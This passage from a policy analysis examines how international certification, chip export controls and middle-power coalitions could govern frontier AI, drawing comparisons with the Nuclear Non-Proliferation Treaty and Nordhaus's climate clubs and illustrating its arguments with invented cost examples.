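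Membership of Pax Silica looks a lot like the certificate in the 2023 proposal, in that it may help a state get chips but does not entitle it to them. The day after the signing, the Commerce Department released its new chip rule, which placed new restrictions on three of the nine partners. The rule set licence requirements for Singapore and the Emirates. It also disrupted Israel's chip designers, because companies based there must already hold a special approval to get the status that lets foreign factories make their advanced chips freely.

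China's group is larger, and its offer is aimed more at developing countries. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). They included Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia. The next day President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, and proposed working more closely with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Xinhua says WAICO aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair" but mentions no audits or trade penalties.

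States can deal with both sides. Indonesia helped found WAICO while its companies were buying American chips, and their suppliers now need licences for those chips. Having a second supplier helps such a country even if it buys little there, because it can point to the alternative when bargaining with the first.

Rivalry between suppliers weakens certification more when the standard is expensive to meet. The small importer in the earlier example had $4 billion of trade at stake, a 90 per cent chance of losing it and a compliance cost of $0.2 billion. It would gain by refusing to comply only if China replaced more than 94 per cent of the lost trade. If compliance cost $1 billion, replacing about 72 per cent would be enough. Chinese models and chips might replace that much for an ordinary office or a small data centre, but probably not for a country like the Emirates that wants to host frontier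 computing.

A more basic problem for the scheme is that most dependent states rely on the United States or China, so those two countries hold most of the leverage over them. A supplier that has not accepted the certificate has little reason to demand one from its customers, and for now each country demands something else. The United States wants its partners to keep chips away from China, and Jacob Helberg, the official who leads Pax Silica, has called laws such as the EU AI Act "innovation killers". China wants its partners to stay out of what its foreign ministry calls closed, exclusive groupings. Certification would put strong pressure on importers of chips and models only if at least one of those two countries made the certificate a condition of supply.

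### Which states are most exposed

The table ranks six kinds of states by how exposed they are, relative to the size of their economies, to losing foreign customers under the import condition and foreign inputs under the export condition. A rank of 1 is the most exposed. The ranks are rough judgements, based on the assumptions that the import condition covers goods made with AI and that most other states enforce both conditions.

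| Kind of state | Losing customers | Losing inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Small trading states with large data centres, such as Singapore and the Emirates | 1 | 1 |
| Makers of chips and chipmaking machines, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands | 2 | 3 |
| China | 3 | 5 |
| Large markets without many frontier developers, such as Brazil and India | 4 | 2 |
| United States | 5 | 6 |
| Poor states with little AI industry, such as Laos | 6 | 4 |

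The first column changes greatly if the import condition covers only AI products. The United States then moves close to the top, because it sells far more AI abroad than any other country, and most others have hardly any such sales to lose. A narrow ban is also easier to enforce, so certified states are most likely to apply the version that puts the most pressure on a leading power. That pressure would still not be strong, given how readily the United States has accepted lost sales before, but it is evidence against the idea that exposure simply falls as a country's AI industry grows.

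Poor states do not fit the division into dependent and leading states very well either. Laos buys its AI abroad, but it exports few goods made with AI and can run downloaded models on modest hardware. Refusing certification might cost it less than building a regulator that could pass the audit. Such states may ignore the regime unless somebody pays for their compliance, which would make them harder to bind than the objection implies.

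Taiwan and the Netherlands depend on American models and customers, but American AI could not keep growing without them. China is nearly self-sufficient in models but short of chips. It ranks low in the column for exposure to losing inputs only because it has already lost so many. If the United States sold it chips freely for five years, China would probably rise to the middle of that column.

The United States ranks last in the same column, but it would move to near the top if Taiwan enforced the export condition, because no other country has built so much on chips from a single foreign manufacturer.

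## Diffusion control and frontier restraint

The American chip rule of November 2026 is diffusion control rather than frontier restraint, because it restricts who may use the best chips but sets no limit on what American companies train with them.

A rule that works perfectly for a year has controlled diffusion if the world's best model is as capable as it would have been without the rule, and its developer uses it just as freely, but fewer others have anything like it. The rule has restrained the frontier if the best model is weaker or arrives later, or if its developer is barred from using it for some kinds of work.

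A rule with a low compute threshold can be less restrictive than one with a higher threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* describes a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would prohibit all training above 2.5 × 10^25 floating-point operations. The sample licence of Trager and colleagues applies from 10^24, a twenty-fifth of that limit, but developers can train above it if their regulator grants them a licence.

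*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) sorts forms of governance by whether they act on development, proliferation or deployment. Diffusion control acts on proliferation, while frontier restraint acts on development, and on deployment when the developer is also the user.

### Three borderline cases

Suppose an American developer trains its next model in the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates would then host advanced chips but gain little AI capability of their own if American staff run the machines and take the finished model home. They would gain some bargaining power, because they could cut off the electricity or seize the chips.

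If the Emirates held a certificate, a leading American developer would need a license from the Emirati regulator to carry out a training run there, so a dependent state could in theory restrain the developer. But the developer could move the run to the United States, so an Emirati refusal would restrain it only if it lacked the computing capacity there.

The case also raises the question of whose certificate counts. In one passage, Trager and colleagues propose that importers check where a developer trained its model. Under that rule, an American company could train in the Emirates and sell to certified countries while the United States stayed uncertified. Elsewhere they require a certificate from every jurisdiction in the supply chain, which would close this loophole if the chain included the developer's home state.

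A Chinese model released for download is a harder case. A rule against releasing it would be diffusion control, because the developer could still train and use whatever it likes. But only China could enforce that rule at the source. Certifying the regulators of a hundred importing countries would not take the file off the internet, and a user who already has a copy no longer needs a supplier. Diffusion control can therefore depend on a leading power's cooperation too, which the simple version of the objection to certification overlooks. This matters because some of these models are already capable. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, can do many of the coding and multi-step tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

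Stealing model weights also spreads a capability without changing the frontier, since the victim keeps its copy. Trager and colleagues think determined states can already steal AI systems. The best protection is security inside the leading laboratories, which their sample licences would require. The United States and China might accept this duty without outside pressure, because neither wants the other to have its models.

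### A developer looks for a lax host

Certification works best against a developer that moves abroad to escape its regulator. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn $6 billion: $4 billion at home, $1 billion in other countries that apply the import condition and $1 billion in the rest of the world. Training costs $2 billion at home or $2.5 billion in a country with lax rules. The figures below are invented and are given in billions of dollars.

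| Situation | Sales | Training cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home refuses a licence, and no country restricts imports | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Home refuses, and only home bars models from the lax host | 2 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Home refuses, and home and the other members bar them | 1 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Home grants a licence and holds a certificate | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Home grants a licence without a certificate, and members bar the model | 5 | 2 | 3 |

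Without import restrictions, the developer moves and earns $3.5 billion. If its home state and the other members refuse models from the lax host, the developer loses money by moving. The export condition might stop the move earlier by keeping chips out of the host country.

If the home state grants the licence, the developer will train there even if the other members refuse the model, because their refusal can only reduce its profit from $4 billion to $3 billion. Certifying more countries that never bought much from the developer would not change its decision.

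The second row shows that a state with a very large market hardly needs an international body to stop its own developers from leaving, because it can close its market to them by itself. For a small state, that isn't enough. If the home market were worth only $0.5 billion and the other members' markets $4.5 billion, a home ban alone would still leave the developer a profit of $3 billion abroad, and only a joint ban would keep it from moving. Certification therefore adds most to the power of small states over their developers, but few of the most advanced developers are based there.

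It also closes the route only for systems that fall below the common minimum. If the home regulator refused a licence because its own rules were stricter than the IAIO's, a certified host could still grant one. A regulator acting in good faith can also license an unsafe system by mistake. As *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes, Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that tests cannot yet give confident assurance that a system is safe.

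### Models that stay inside the laboratory

The import condition applies when a product crosses a border. If a developer uses a model only in its own laboratory, for instance to write code and run experiments for the next model, it exports nothing that another country could refuse.

The gap is narrower on paper. The sample licences apply before training, so a certified state would have to license a model even if nobody outside the company ever used it. The import condition also covers AI used to develop a product, so an internal model that helped build a chatbot for export would have to come from a certified jurisdiction too.

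Importers would struggle to enforce this, because testing a chatbot would not reveal which internal models were used to build it. The bigger weakness is that developers whose home state has no certificate lose no further sales by training another internal model, since other countries already refuse their products.

The ban might even free chips for internal research. A company with a million chips that uses 300,000 of them to serve customers in certified countries could switch those chips to research once it lost the customers. It would have less money for the next generation of chips, which should slow it down later. But the penalty could speed up a reckless developer's research for the first year or so, even though it was meant to restrain that developer.

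### Systems built for the state

Trager and colleagues had sensible reasons in 2023 for leaving out military and intelligence AI. Private companies were building most of the leading systems. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI and the US government about $3 billion. Arms control is also slow and often fails, so they did not want civilian rules to wait for it. They expected those rules to influence armed forces indirectly, because armies rely heavily on civilian technology.

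The exclusion depends on who builds a system. A commercial model that an army later bought would still have needed a civilian licence, but a government could take a project out of the regime by putting it under its own authority. A developer that had failed to get a civilian licence could then seek a defence contract and avoid the requirement without moving abroad. The country's trading partners could not claim a breach, because the rules would allow it. Emery-Xu and colleagues point to a similar exemption in some national rules on biological and chemical weapons research, which let governments do otherwise prohibited work to develop countermeasures.

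Robert Trager co-wrote both the certification proposal and the 2024 paper. In the 2024 paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues still see great promise in tying market access to standards for civilian AI, but they conclude that this would not stop a race in military AI because it includes no military rules. The leverage objection, by contrast, would apply even if the IAIO covered every system a state built.

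Including military AI would also be difficult. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers on the race to build AI with broad, human-level abilities, argues that traditional arms control suits this technology badly. It suggests, among other ideas, an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Certification assumes that separation, but a sufficiently capable model probably has both kinds of use.

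### How much delay controls can buy

Diffusion control could be worthwhile even if it restrained nobody at the frontier, provided it kept dangerous capabilities from others for long enough. Open-weight models limit that delay. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch AI's capabilities index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the lag had grown slightly since October 2025.

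Other measurements suggest a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But the post concedes that private tests may exaggerate the gap, because testers may run open models through outside companies that serve them poorly.

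A state cut off from closed models might fall four to eight months behind, as long as developers kept releasing open ones. That is long enough for a software company to fix many of the weaknesses a new model can find, but far too short to build new defences against engineered diseases. These estimates exclude any better models that developers have not released, so the state may be further behind the true frontier.

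Chip controls delay a state longer if it wants to train its own models. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each performing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about a month to reach 10^24 operations and about eight years to reach 10^26, the level at which the Biden administration's 2023 executive order required developers to report. A smuggler who delivered a thousand chips would therefore help the buyer past the 2023 licence threshold but would not make the buyer a frontier developer.

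Better algorithms shorten this delay. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that progress in computer vision halves the computation needed to train a model every six months. If language models improved at the same rate, a result that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^24 in a little over three years, and the thousand chips could then produce it in a month.

The number of chips a state has also limits how widely it can use a model it has downloaded. A state with a thousandth of an American company's computing power could run roughly a thousandth as many copies.

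The reported smuggling through Malaysia and Singapore matters more when the buyers are Chinese developers, because they can add the chips to a large existing stock. The amount smuggled is very uncertain because smugglers hide their sales. Rented computing power is even harder to control, because no chip crosses a border. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider non-proliferation relatively easy to monitor, since tracking goods between states is less intrusive than tracking what happens inside them. Renting removes much of that advantage, because a chipmaker in California can't easily tell who is using a data centre in Malaysia.

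Certification could do a lot to improve diffusion control without requiring the United States or China to accept limits on their own developers. The American rule relies on what the supplier knows about a foreign data centre, but under certification, Malaysia would have to make its data centres report customers who train frontier models. Malaysia has strong reasons to cooperate because its data centres need foreign chips.

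### Whether controlling others helps to restrain the leaders

Companies often argue that strict rules will only help their foreign competitors. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that the French developer Mistral made this kind of argument when lobbying European regulators to relax their rules on general-purpose AI. If every plausible host country enforced the same minimum rules, developers could no longer credibly threaten to move somewhere laxer, and governments would have less reason to attract them with weak rules.

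Trager and colleagues add that firms under strict rules may lobby for other countries to adopt them. This motive probably contributed to American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. A developer that opposed regulation at first might therefore later campaign to extend it.

But the concern about competitors extends beyond havens. Mistral's main rivals are American and Chinese, so certifying Brazil or Singapore would not answer its complaint. In Washington, opponents of regulation worry more about Chinese developers overtaking American ones than about American developers moving abroad, and closing the havens would not address that worry.

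Nuclear arms control offers a better reason to expect some help. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that non-proliferation supported the START treaties, in which Washington and Moscow limited their deployed warheads, because each might have wanted more warheads if it had faced more nuclear-armed states. The United States and China might likewise find it easier to accept a joint limit on AI training if no third country could overtake them both.

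However, a developer that doesn't know whether it will win a race has some reason to want limits on everyone, including itself, and Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that interest to fade as the developer grows more confident of winning. They think it may then prefer rules that keep newcomers out. Partial controls can also make newcomers more dangerous, because a state with little computing power may be less willing to use any of it for safety.

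Neither effect is likely to be large now. Third countries are so far behind the United States and China that holding them back does little to change how the two see each other.

### Why non-proliferation is easier to agree on

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare several ways to govern a powerful technology. They call one of them "NPT+", after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). It would keep the technology within a small club, set norms for how the club used it and compensate everyone else, perhaps with access to the finished models.

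| Approach | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National standards | How firms build and use AI at home | Countries can gain by cutting corners |
| NPT+ | Which states have the technology | The club's members can keep racing |
| Verifiable limits | What anyone may develop, including the leaders | Requires intrusive inspection of great powers |
| International monopoly | Everyone except one shared body | States must trust that body with enormous power |

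Certification combines the first two approaches. The import condition supports common national standards, and the export condition works like non-proliferation.

Non-proliferation is easier to set up than the last two approaches, partly because fewer governments have to agree. Suppliers can withhold a technology without the buyers' consent, and the United States imposed its chip controls on China unilaterally. Powerful states also like rules that protect their lead. They have less to fear from cheating, too, because the tenth country to get nuclear weapons changes the balance of power far less than the first.

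Diffusion control tends to erode. Excluded states suffer economically and protest, while firms inside the club want to sell to them. Western countries replaced their strict Cold War export controls with the weaker Wassenaar Arrangement after the Soviet threat ended. Great powers are also tempted to overlook violations by their friends.

Whether non-proliferation would be enough for AI depends largely on whether developers still have an incentive to take risks. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each survive a nuclear attack and strike back, another warhead added little, so they could safely stop racing. AI may reach a similar point if developers learn to build safe systems that are nearly as capable as any others. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that if each advance continues to offer a large advantage, limiting the number of competitors would reduce the danger but not prevent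 an eventual disaster.

Verifiable limits would deal with that danger directly, but the same paper finds no clear case of major powers agreeing not to develop a powerful military technology that had no substitute. Many major powers gave up biological weapons in the 1970s, when nuclear weapons already deterred attack much better. The United States accepted limits on missile defences when the defences hardly worked, and left the treaty once the technology looked more promising.

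This is a serious warning for anyone who hopes for frontier restraint, but the test is hard to pass. A weapon usually looks less essential once states have agreed to ban it, and almost any weapon has some substitute. Such agreements have been rare, but that does not prove they are impossible.

### The unequal bargain over nuclear weapons

The NPT, in force since 1970, openly divides its members into two classes. The United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China may keep nuclear weapons because they had tested one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire any. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects them to check that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. The five may offer some of their civilian sites for inspection, but the treaty does not oblige them to.

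In return, the treaty recognises every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology. Article VI also commits all members, including the five, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament, but it sets no deadline or penalty.

The five have kept this promise only in part. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000, mostly through American and Russian cuts. But none of the five has given up its weapons, and China is building more.

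Few members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty have left or cheated, which suggests that its unequal duties have not seriously weakened compliance. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea is the only member to have announced its withdrawal. Iraq, Libya and North Korea ran secret weapons programmes while they were members, but fear of enemies and regional ambition explain those programmes better than anger about Article VI, the disarmament clause. Many members also had positive reasons to comply, such as American protection.

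Resentment of the nuclear powers has done more damage when they have asked other states for something new. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil refused any tightening of its duties under the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. Brazil has long declined the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. It also wants to protect its own enrichment technology, so the complaint about disarmament may be partly an excuse. In 2017, 122 states voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty stayed away from the negotiations.

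Certification would be more vulnerable to this kind of resistance because the IAIO would have to revise its thresholds every few years as algorithms improved, whereas the basic duty not to build a bomb has stayed the same since 1970. Each revision would require more of dependent states and give them an occasion to ask what the United States and China had done.

On paper, the IAIO would be fairer than the NPT because every regulator would face the same audit. It would become unequal only if the leading powers stayed out or kept their certificates after failing the audit. That could cause more resentment than the inequality everyone had accepted in the NPT's text.

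Resentment probably would not make dependent states leave. In the earlier example, the small importer expected to lose $2.7 billion a year by refusing a standard that cost it $0.2 billion. Its resentment would have to outweigh the difference of $2.5 billion a year to change its decision. It could protest more cheaply by passing the audit and then enforcing the rules half-heartedly, which would weaken diffusion control but let the state keep its certificate.

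### Where the nuclear comparison fails

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) warns that the nuclear model raises false expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. The warning is fair when people expect inspectors to control AI as they control uranium. A country can use nuclear electricity without a bomb, and inspectors can measure its nuclear material. But an AI model that helps a chemist design medicines may also help design poisons, and anyone who has the weights can copy them. This makes it much harder to compensate excluded states with the peaceful benefits alone. Access through a supplier's servers would help, but the supplier could withdraw it overnight, as Anthropic's foreign customers found in June 2026.

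In one respect, AI is easier to control than nuclear technology was. Advanced chips come from a very narrow supply chain, and few organisations can afford to train a leading model. Emery-Xu and colleagues think these economies of scale might keep the leaders permanently ahead. That would strengthen diffusion control but also leave the leaders freer from outside pressure.

The greatest difference may be in how the two leading powers see the spread of the technology. The United States and the Soviet Union both feared that more states would get nuclear weapons and worked together to prevent it, despite the Cold War. Trager and colleagues believe that today's great powers share an interest in stopping smaller actors from threatening them with AI, for instance by using open models. Even so, Chinese developers are still giving away models that trail the best closed ones by only a few months.

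## Pressure from a coalition of other states

The best reply to the objection that certification binds dependent states more than the United States and China is that the two powers' trading partners could act together. Individually, these partners have little leverage. Canada or South Korea could hardly hurt the United States by refusing its AI, and either would risk retaliation. But together such countries have a bigger economy than the United States, and some of them make hardware that American AI cannot do without.

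### How big the coalition could be

*Capability club*, an article from the European think tank ECFR, suggests a plausible group of "AI middle powers": the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. The table compares them with the leading powers, using rounded International Monetary Fund estimates for 2025. The estimates are at market exchange rates because foreign sellers want dollars.

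| Economy | Share of world output (%) |
|---|---|
| European Union | 18 |
| Japan | 3.7 |
| India | 3.5 |
| Britain | 3.4 |
| Canada | 1.9 |
| South Korea | 1.6 |
| Australia | 1.6 |
| All seven | 34 |
| United States | 26 |
| China | 17 |

An import ban would stop AI sales, so the coalition's share of those sales matters more than its share of economic output. Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of that share. American customers provided nearly two-thirds of the company's $4.6 billion revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), so a little over a third came from abroad. If foreign sales were proportional to economic output, with none in China, the seven members would account for about 59 per cent of them, or a fifth of Anthropic's total revenue. Most of the members are rich and probably buy more than this, but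 even 80 per cent of foreign sales would be little more than a quarter of the total.

Anthropic is less exposed to pressure from other states than its number of users abroad suggests. Reuters' *Anthropic to triple overseas workforce as AI demand soars beyond US* (2025) reported that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude, the company's chatbot, came from outside the United States. But subscriptions brought in only $789 million in 2025, compared with about $3.8 billion from customers who pay by the amount they use.

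Losing a fifth of its revenue would still worry Anthropic, which by early 2026 had promised to spend more than $417 billion on computing over the long term, but it would worry the company less while sales were growing so fast. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). At that growth rate, it would make up the lost fifth in about a month. Anthropic does not expect to keep growing that fast, but even if sales only doubled each year, recovery would take about four months. Other developers may sell more abroad, and a ban would hurt every developer more once the market stopped growing.

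### The climate club

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) worked out how a group of countries could use trade to enforce a costly rule. Climate agreements tend to fail because each country pays the full cost of cutting its emissions while most of the benefit goes to others. In the simplest version of his model, a country acting alone sets a carbon price equal to its share of world output multiplied by the worldwide damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. If that damage is $25, a country that produces a tenth of world output charges $2.50 a ton.

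Members of Nordhaus's club would keep their carbon price at or above an agreed minimum. They would also charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of the goods' carbon content. Nordhaus simulated whether 15 countries and regions, each acting in its own interest, would join under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

With no tariff, no region joined the coalition. At a carbon price of $25, a 3 per cent tariff secured all the possible gains from cooperation, and at $50 a 5 per cent tariff secured nearly all of them. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 per cent tariff, because the cost of cutting emissions rises steeply with the carbon price while the harm from a given tariff stays the same.

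In these simulations, being large did not protect a state from pressure to join. The United States joined in 70 per cent of the combinations that included a tariff and China in 63 per cent, close to the average of 68 per cent.

In Nordhaus's worked example, the carbon price is $25, the tariff is 4 per cent and the other rich countries have already joined. Joining costs the United States $8.2 billion a year, which is the extra expense of cutting emissions minus the climate damage it avoids at home. Staying out costs it $15.6 billion in trade, so it would join for that reason alone. As a member it would also gain $36.7 billion by charging the tariff to the remaining outsiders, which brings the net advantage of joining to $44.1 billion.

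But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, and he wanted governments to amend trade law to forbid retaliation. Without that assumption, the result is fragile. The $36.7 billion shrinks as outsiders join and falls to zero when none are left. If every other country joined and the tariff were 2 per cent, staying out would cost the United States $10 billion, only $1.8 billion more than joining. If retaliation recovered more than that $1.8 billion, the United States would stay out.

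It might easily do so. In the same model, an extra 1 per cent American tariff on Chinese goods raises American income by 0.1 per cent, or more than $10 billion at the time. China and the other members would probably respond with higher tariffs of their own, and the model does not cover the resulting trade war. The threat of a trade war alone made the EU retreat in the dispute over its carbon charge on airlines.

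An AI ban would be harder to maintain than a climate tariff. In Nordhaus's model, small tariffs leave the countries that charge them slightly better off, and he chose tariffs partly because most sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them. A country that bans American models loses useful tools and collects no revenue.

Nordhaus also rejected tariffs based on the carbon content of each product, because they miss too many emissions. Coal-fired power stations in the United States emit a great deal, but the country exports less than 1 per cent of its electricity. An import condition limited to AI products would have the same weakness, since a developer may keep its most dangerous work inside the laboratory.

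Nordhaus's reasoning suggests a much broader penalty. In the earlier example, the leading power had $150 billion of trade at stake and would lose $200 billion by accepting a demanding standard. Even if a united coalition raised the likelihood of enforcement to 90 per cent, it would need to threaten about $556 billion of trade, assuming that the leading power could still replace 60 per cent of it. Only a penalty on trade in general could reach that sum. Nordhaus warned that governments should not use his method for every worthy cause, because it puts the open trading system at risk.

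### Sharing the cost of retaliation

A coalition can reduce the fear of retaliation that keeps single states from enforcing. The mid-sized state in the earlier example valued enforcement at $1 billion a year but expected it to cost $2.5 billion, mostly because of a 50 per cent chance of retaliation worth $4 billion. Suppose ten such states agree to split any losses from retaliation, and the leading power targets only one of them, with the same chance and size of loss. Each state then expects to pay $0.2 billion towards that loss and $0.5 billion for its own enforcement. The total of $0.7 billion is less than the $1 billion each gains, so all ten enforce.

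The leading power could instead punish all ten states equally, which would bring each state's expected cost back to $2.5 billion, but it would then have to give up ten times as much of its own trade.

A more promising tactic would be to offer one member a private exemption. Once the first state accepts, each of the others bears a larger share of any future loss and has more reason to ask for the same deal. The coalition could fine members that leave, but a state under American pressure might refuse to pay. Money would also do little to make up for losing military protection or a model that defends hospitals against hackers.

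The United States already tries to influence which AI groups other countries join. In August 2026, The Next Web reported that the United States had drafted a letter warning 35 countries that had joined American AI initiatives not to also join China's rival framework. A coalition that applied the same standard to the United States and China might provoke less anger than a Chinese one, but it would threaten American companies more directly.

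### The EU's AI Act

The EU already makes access to its market depend on AI rules. Its AI Act binds the company that supplies a model, so an American developer can comply without the US government's approval. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Models trained with more than 10^25 operations are presumed to pose "systemic risk", and their developers must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

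The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and call on a developer to change the model or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's foreign sales are proportional to each country's economic output, the EU provides about 11 per cent of its revenue, so losing the European market for a year would cost it more than three times the largest fine.

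Most big American developers cooperated. In 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which sets out one way to meet the duties. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign at all. The companies that signed did so before the Commission could fine anyone, which suggests that they found the code easy to follow, expected enforcement or valued their reputation in Europe. Signatories commit to roughly the kind of testing and reporting that the leverage test predicts a coalition could obtain, but the code does not stop anyone from training a more capable model.

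The American government was more hostile. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. That December his trade office named European companies it might restrict in return, including Mistral, SAP and Siemens. Both threats concerned digital regulation in general, but the Commission could expect similar ones if it took a leading American model off the market.

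A few months is too short a time to judge whether the Commission will risk that. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* reports that the policy analyst Anton Leicht considers enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. He also thinks European technology rules once worked abroad because few American politicians paid attention to them, which is no longer true.

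### Whether European rules spread

European rules can affect how a company behaves elsewhere if running one global system is cheaper than running two. This "Brussels effect" helped to spread the EU's data protection rules. The same survey describes a disagreement about whether it will extend to AI. Christoph (2026) argues that companies can sell an identical model everywhere and prepare the full documentation only for Europe, because paperwork costs little compared with training. Iradukunda (2025) argues that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and that customising a model for each market would cost too much.

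Both can be right, depending on the duty. A developer that removes dangerous knowledge of viruses from its training data will probably sell the safer model worldwide, but it can give a risk report to EU regulators alone. Companies may instead keep the product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that could handle images as well as text. Meta blamed unpredictable regulation.

The other members of a coalition would have little to enforce at first. The survey covers twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, and sixteen of them address at least three of its four areas, which run from risk assessment to incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Britain, Canada and Japan would therefore need new laws before they could join the EU in blocking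 an American model, and the American government would have time to lobby against each law.

### The hardware chokepoints

A coalition would have more power over chips than over sales. Leading AI chips depend on TSMC's factories in Taiwan, ASML's machines from the Netherlands, and high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of this memory, and the American company Micron makes most of the rest.

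Because each chip needs all of these things, Taiwan alone could stop nearly all production, and South Korea could stop much of it. Joint action would therefore do little more damage than Taiwan could do alone. Its main value would be political, since the United States could not single out one government to blame.

A promise from Canada or Spain to share the losses would not replace American military protection. It is therefore unlikely to be enough for Taiwan, which relies on American support against China, or for South Korea, which hosts about 28,500 American troops and depends on American nuclear protection against North Korea. Chips are also South Korea's largest export, so it would lose some of its best customers.

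The Netherlands has more freedom, but it has mostly used its chokepoint to support the United States. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has never allowed ASML to sell its most advanced machines to China. Those machines contain important American parts, which gives Washington legal leverage over where they are sold.

The Dutch do resist the United States when it threatens ASML's business. IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026) reports that Congress is adding the MATCH Act, which would further limit the sale and servicing of older ASML machines in China, to its annual defence bill, and that the Netherlands and France strongly oppose the act. But the Dutch are resisting so that ASML can sell more machines, and a coalition would need it to sell fewer.

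ASML itself would probably lobby against a demanding AI standard. It makes only 1 per cent of its revenue in Europe, it has put €1.7 billion into the AI developer Mistral, and in December 2026 it joined seven other large companies in calling for lighter European regulation.

The American group Pax Silica also makes a boycott less likely. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists the Netherlands and South Korea among its members. When 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity in June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

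The chip-making countries might manage the milder step of requiring buyers to report where they install advanced chips and delaying shipments to those who refuse. This would cost American companies little, so the US government would find retaliation harder to justify at home. It would also give a certifying body much of the information it needs, though it would not limit what anyone trains.

### The September 2026 statement

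In September 2026, 22 leaders backed a call for control of frontier models, which shows that a large group of middle powers at least agrees on what it wants. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call. Its supporters include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, the European Commission, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates (Hindustan Times, 2026).

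The leaders want developers to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the leaders did not call outright for a slowdown.

The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the statement, which creates no binding duty and leaves the thresholds for international action to later negotiations. The Commission president signed it, but she cannot commit France or any other EU member state. If her signature counted for the whole EU, the signatories would represent about a quarter of world output. Several signatories, including Finland and Norway, also belong to Pax Silica and would risk their place in it by putting pressure on the United States.

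Britain may yet join a similar effort. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised at the UN to lead work on a global AI agreement, and Britain will chair the G20 in 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) describes the September statement as a possible sign that middle powers are building the means to coordinate. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for like-minded countries to build and govern AI together.

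### Proposals for a middle-power agreement

Some campaigners have drafted a treaty that middle powers could start by themselves. It aims to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Members would withhold AI hardware and software from outsiders and restrict imports of their AI services. If an outsider's research crossed agreed limits, all members would impose the same penalties at the same time, starting with tighter export controls and escalating to complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

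The treaty would take effect once its members had 20 per cent of world output and 20 per cent of the world's population. The known signatories of the September statement, together with the whole EU, would meet the output threshold but have only about 9 per cent of the population. Adding India would allow them to meet both thresholds, but India had joined Pax Silica by June 2026, according to The National.

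The campaigners' most interesting argument is that, as the coalition grows, either leading power could badly weaken the other by joining it. If the United States joined the seven economies in the table, China would face a bloc with 60 per cent of world output. But the United States would have to accept the limits itself, so it would join only if it feared Chinese progress more than it valued its own.

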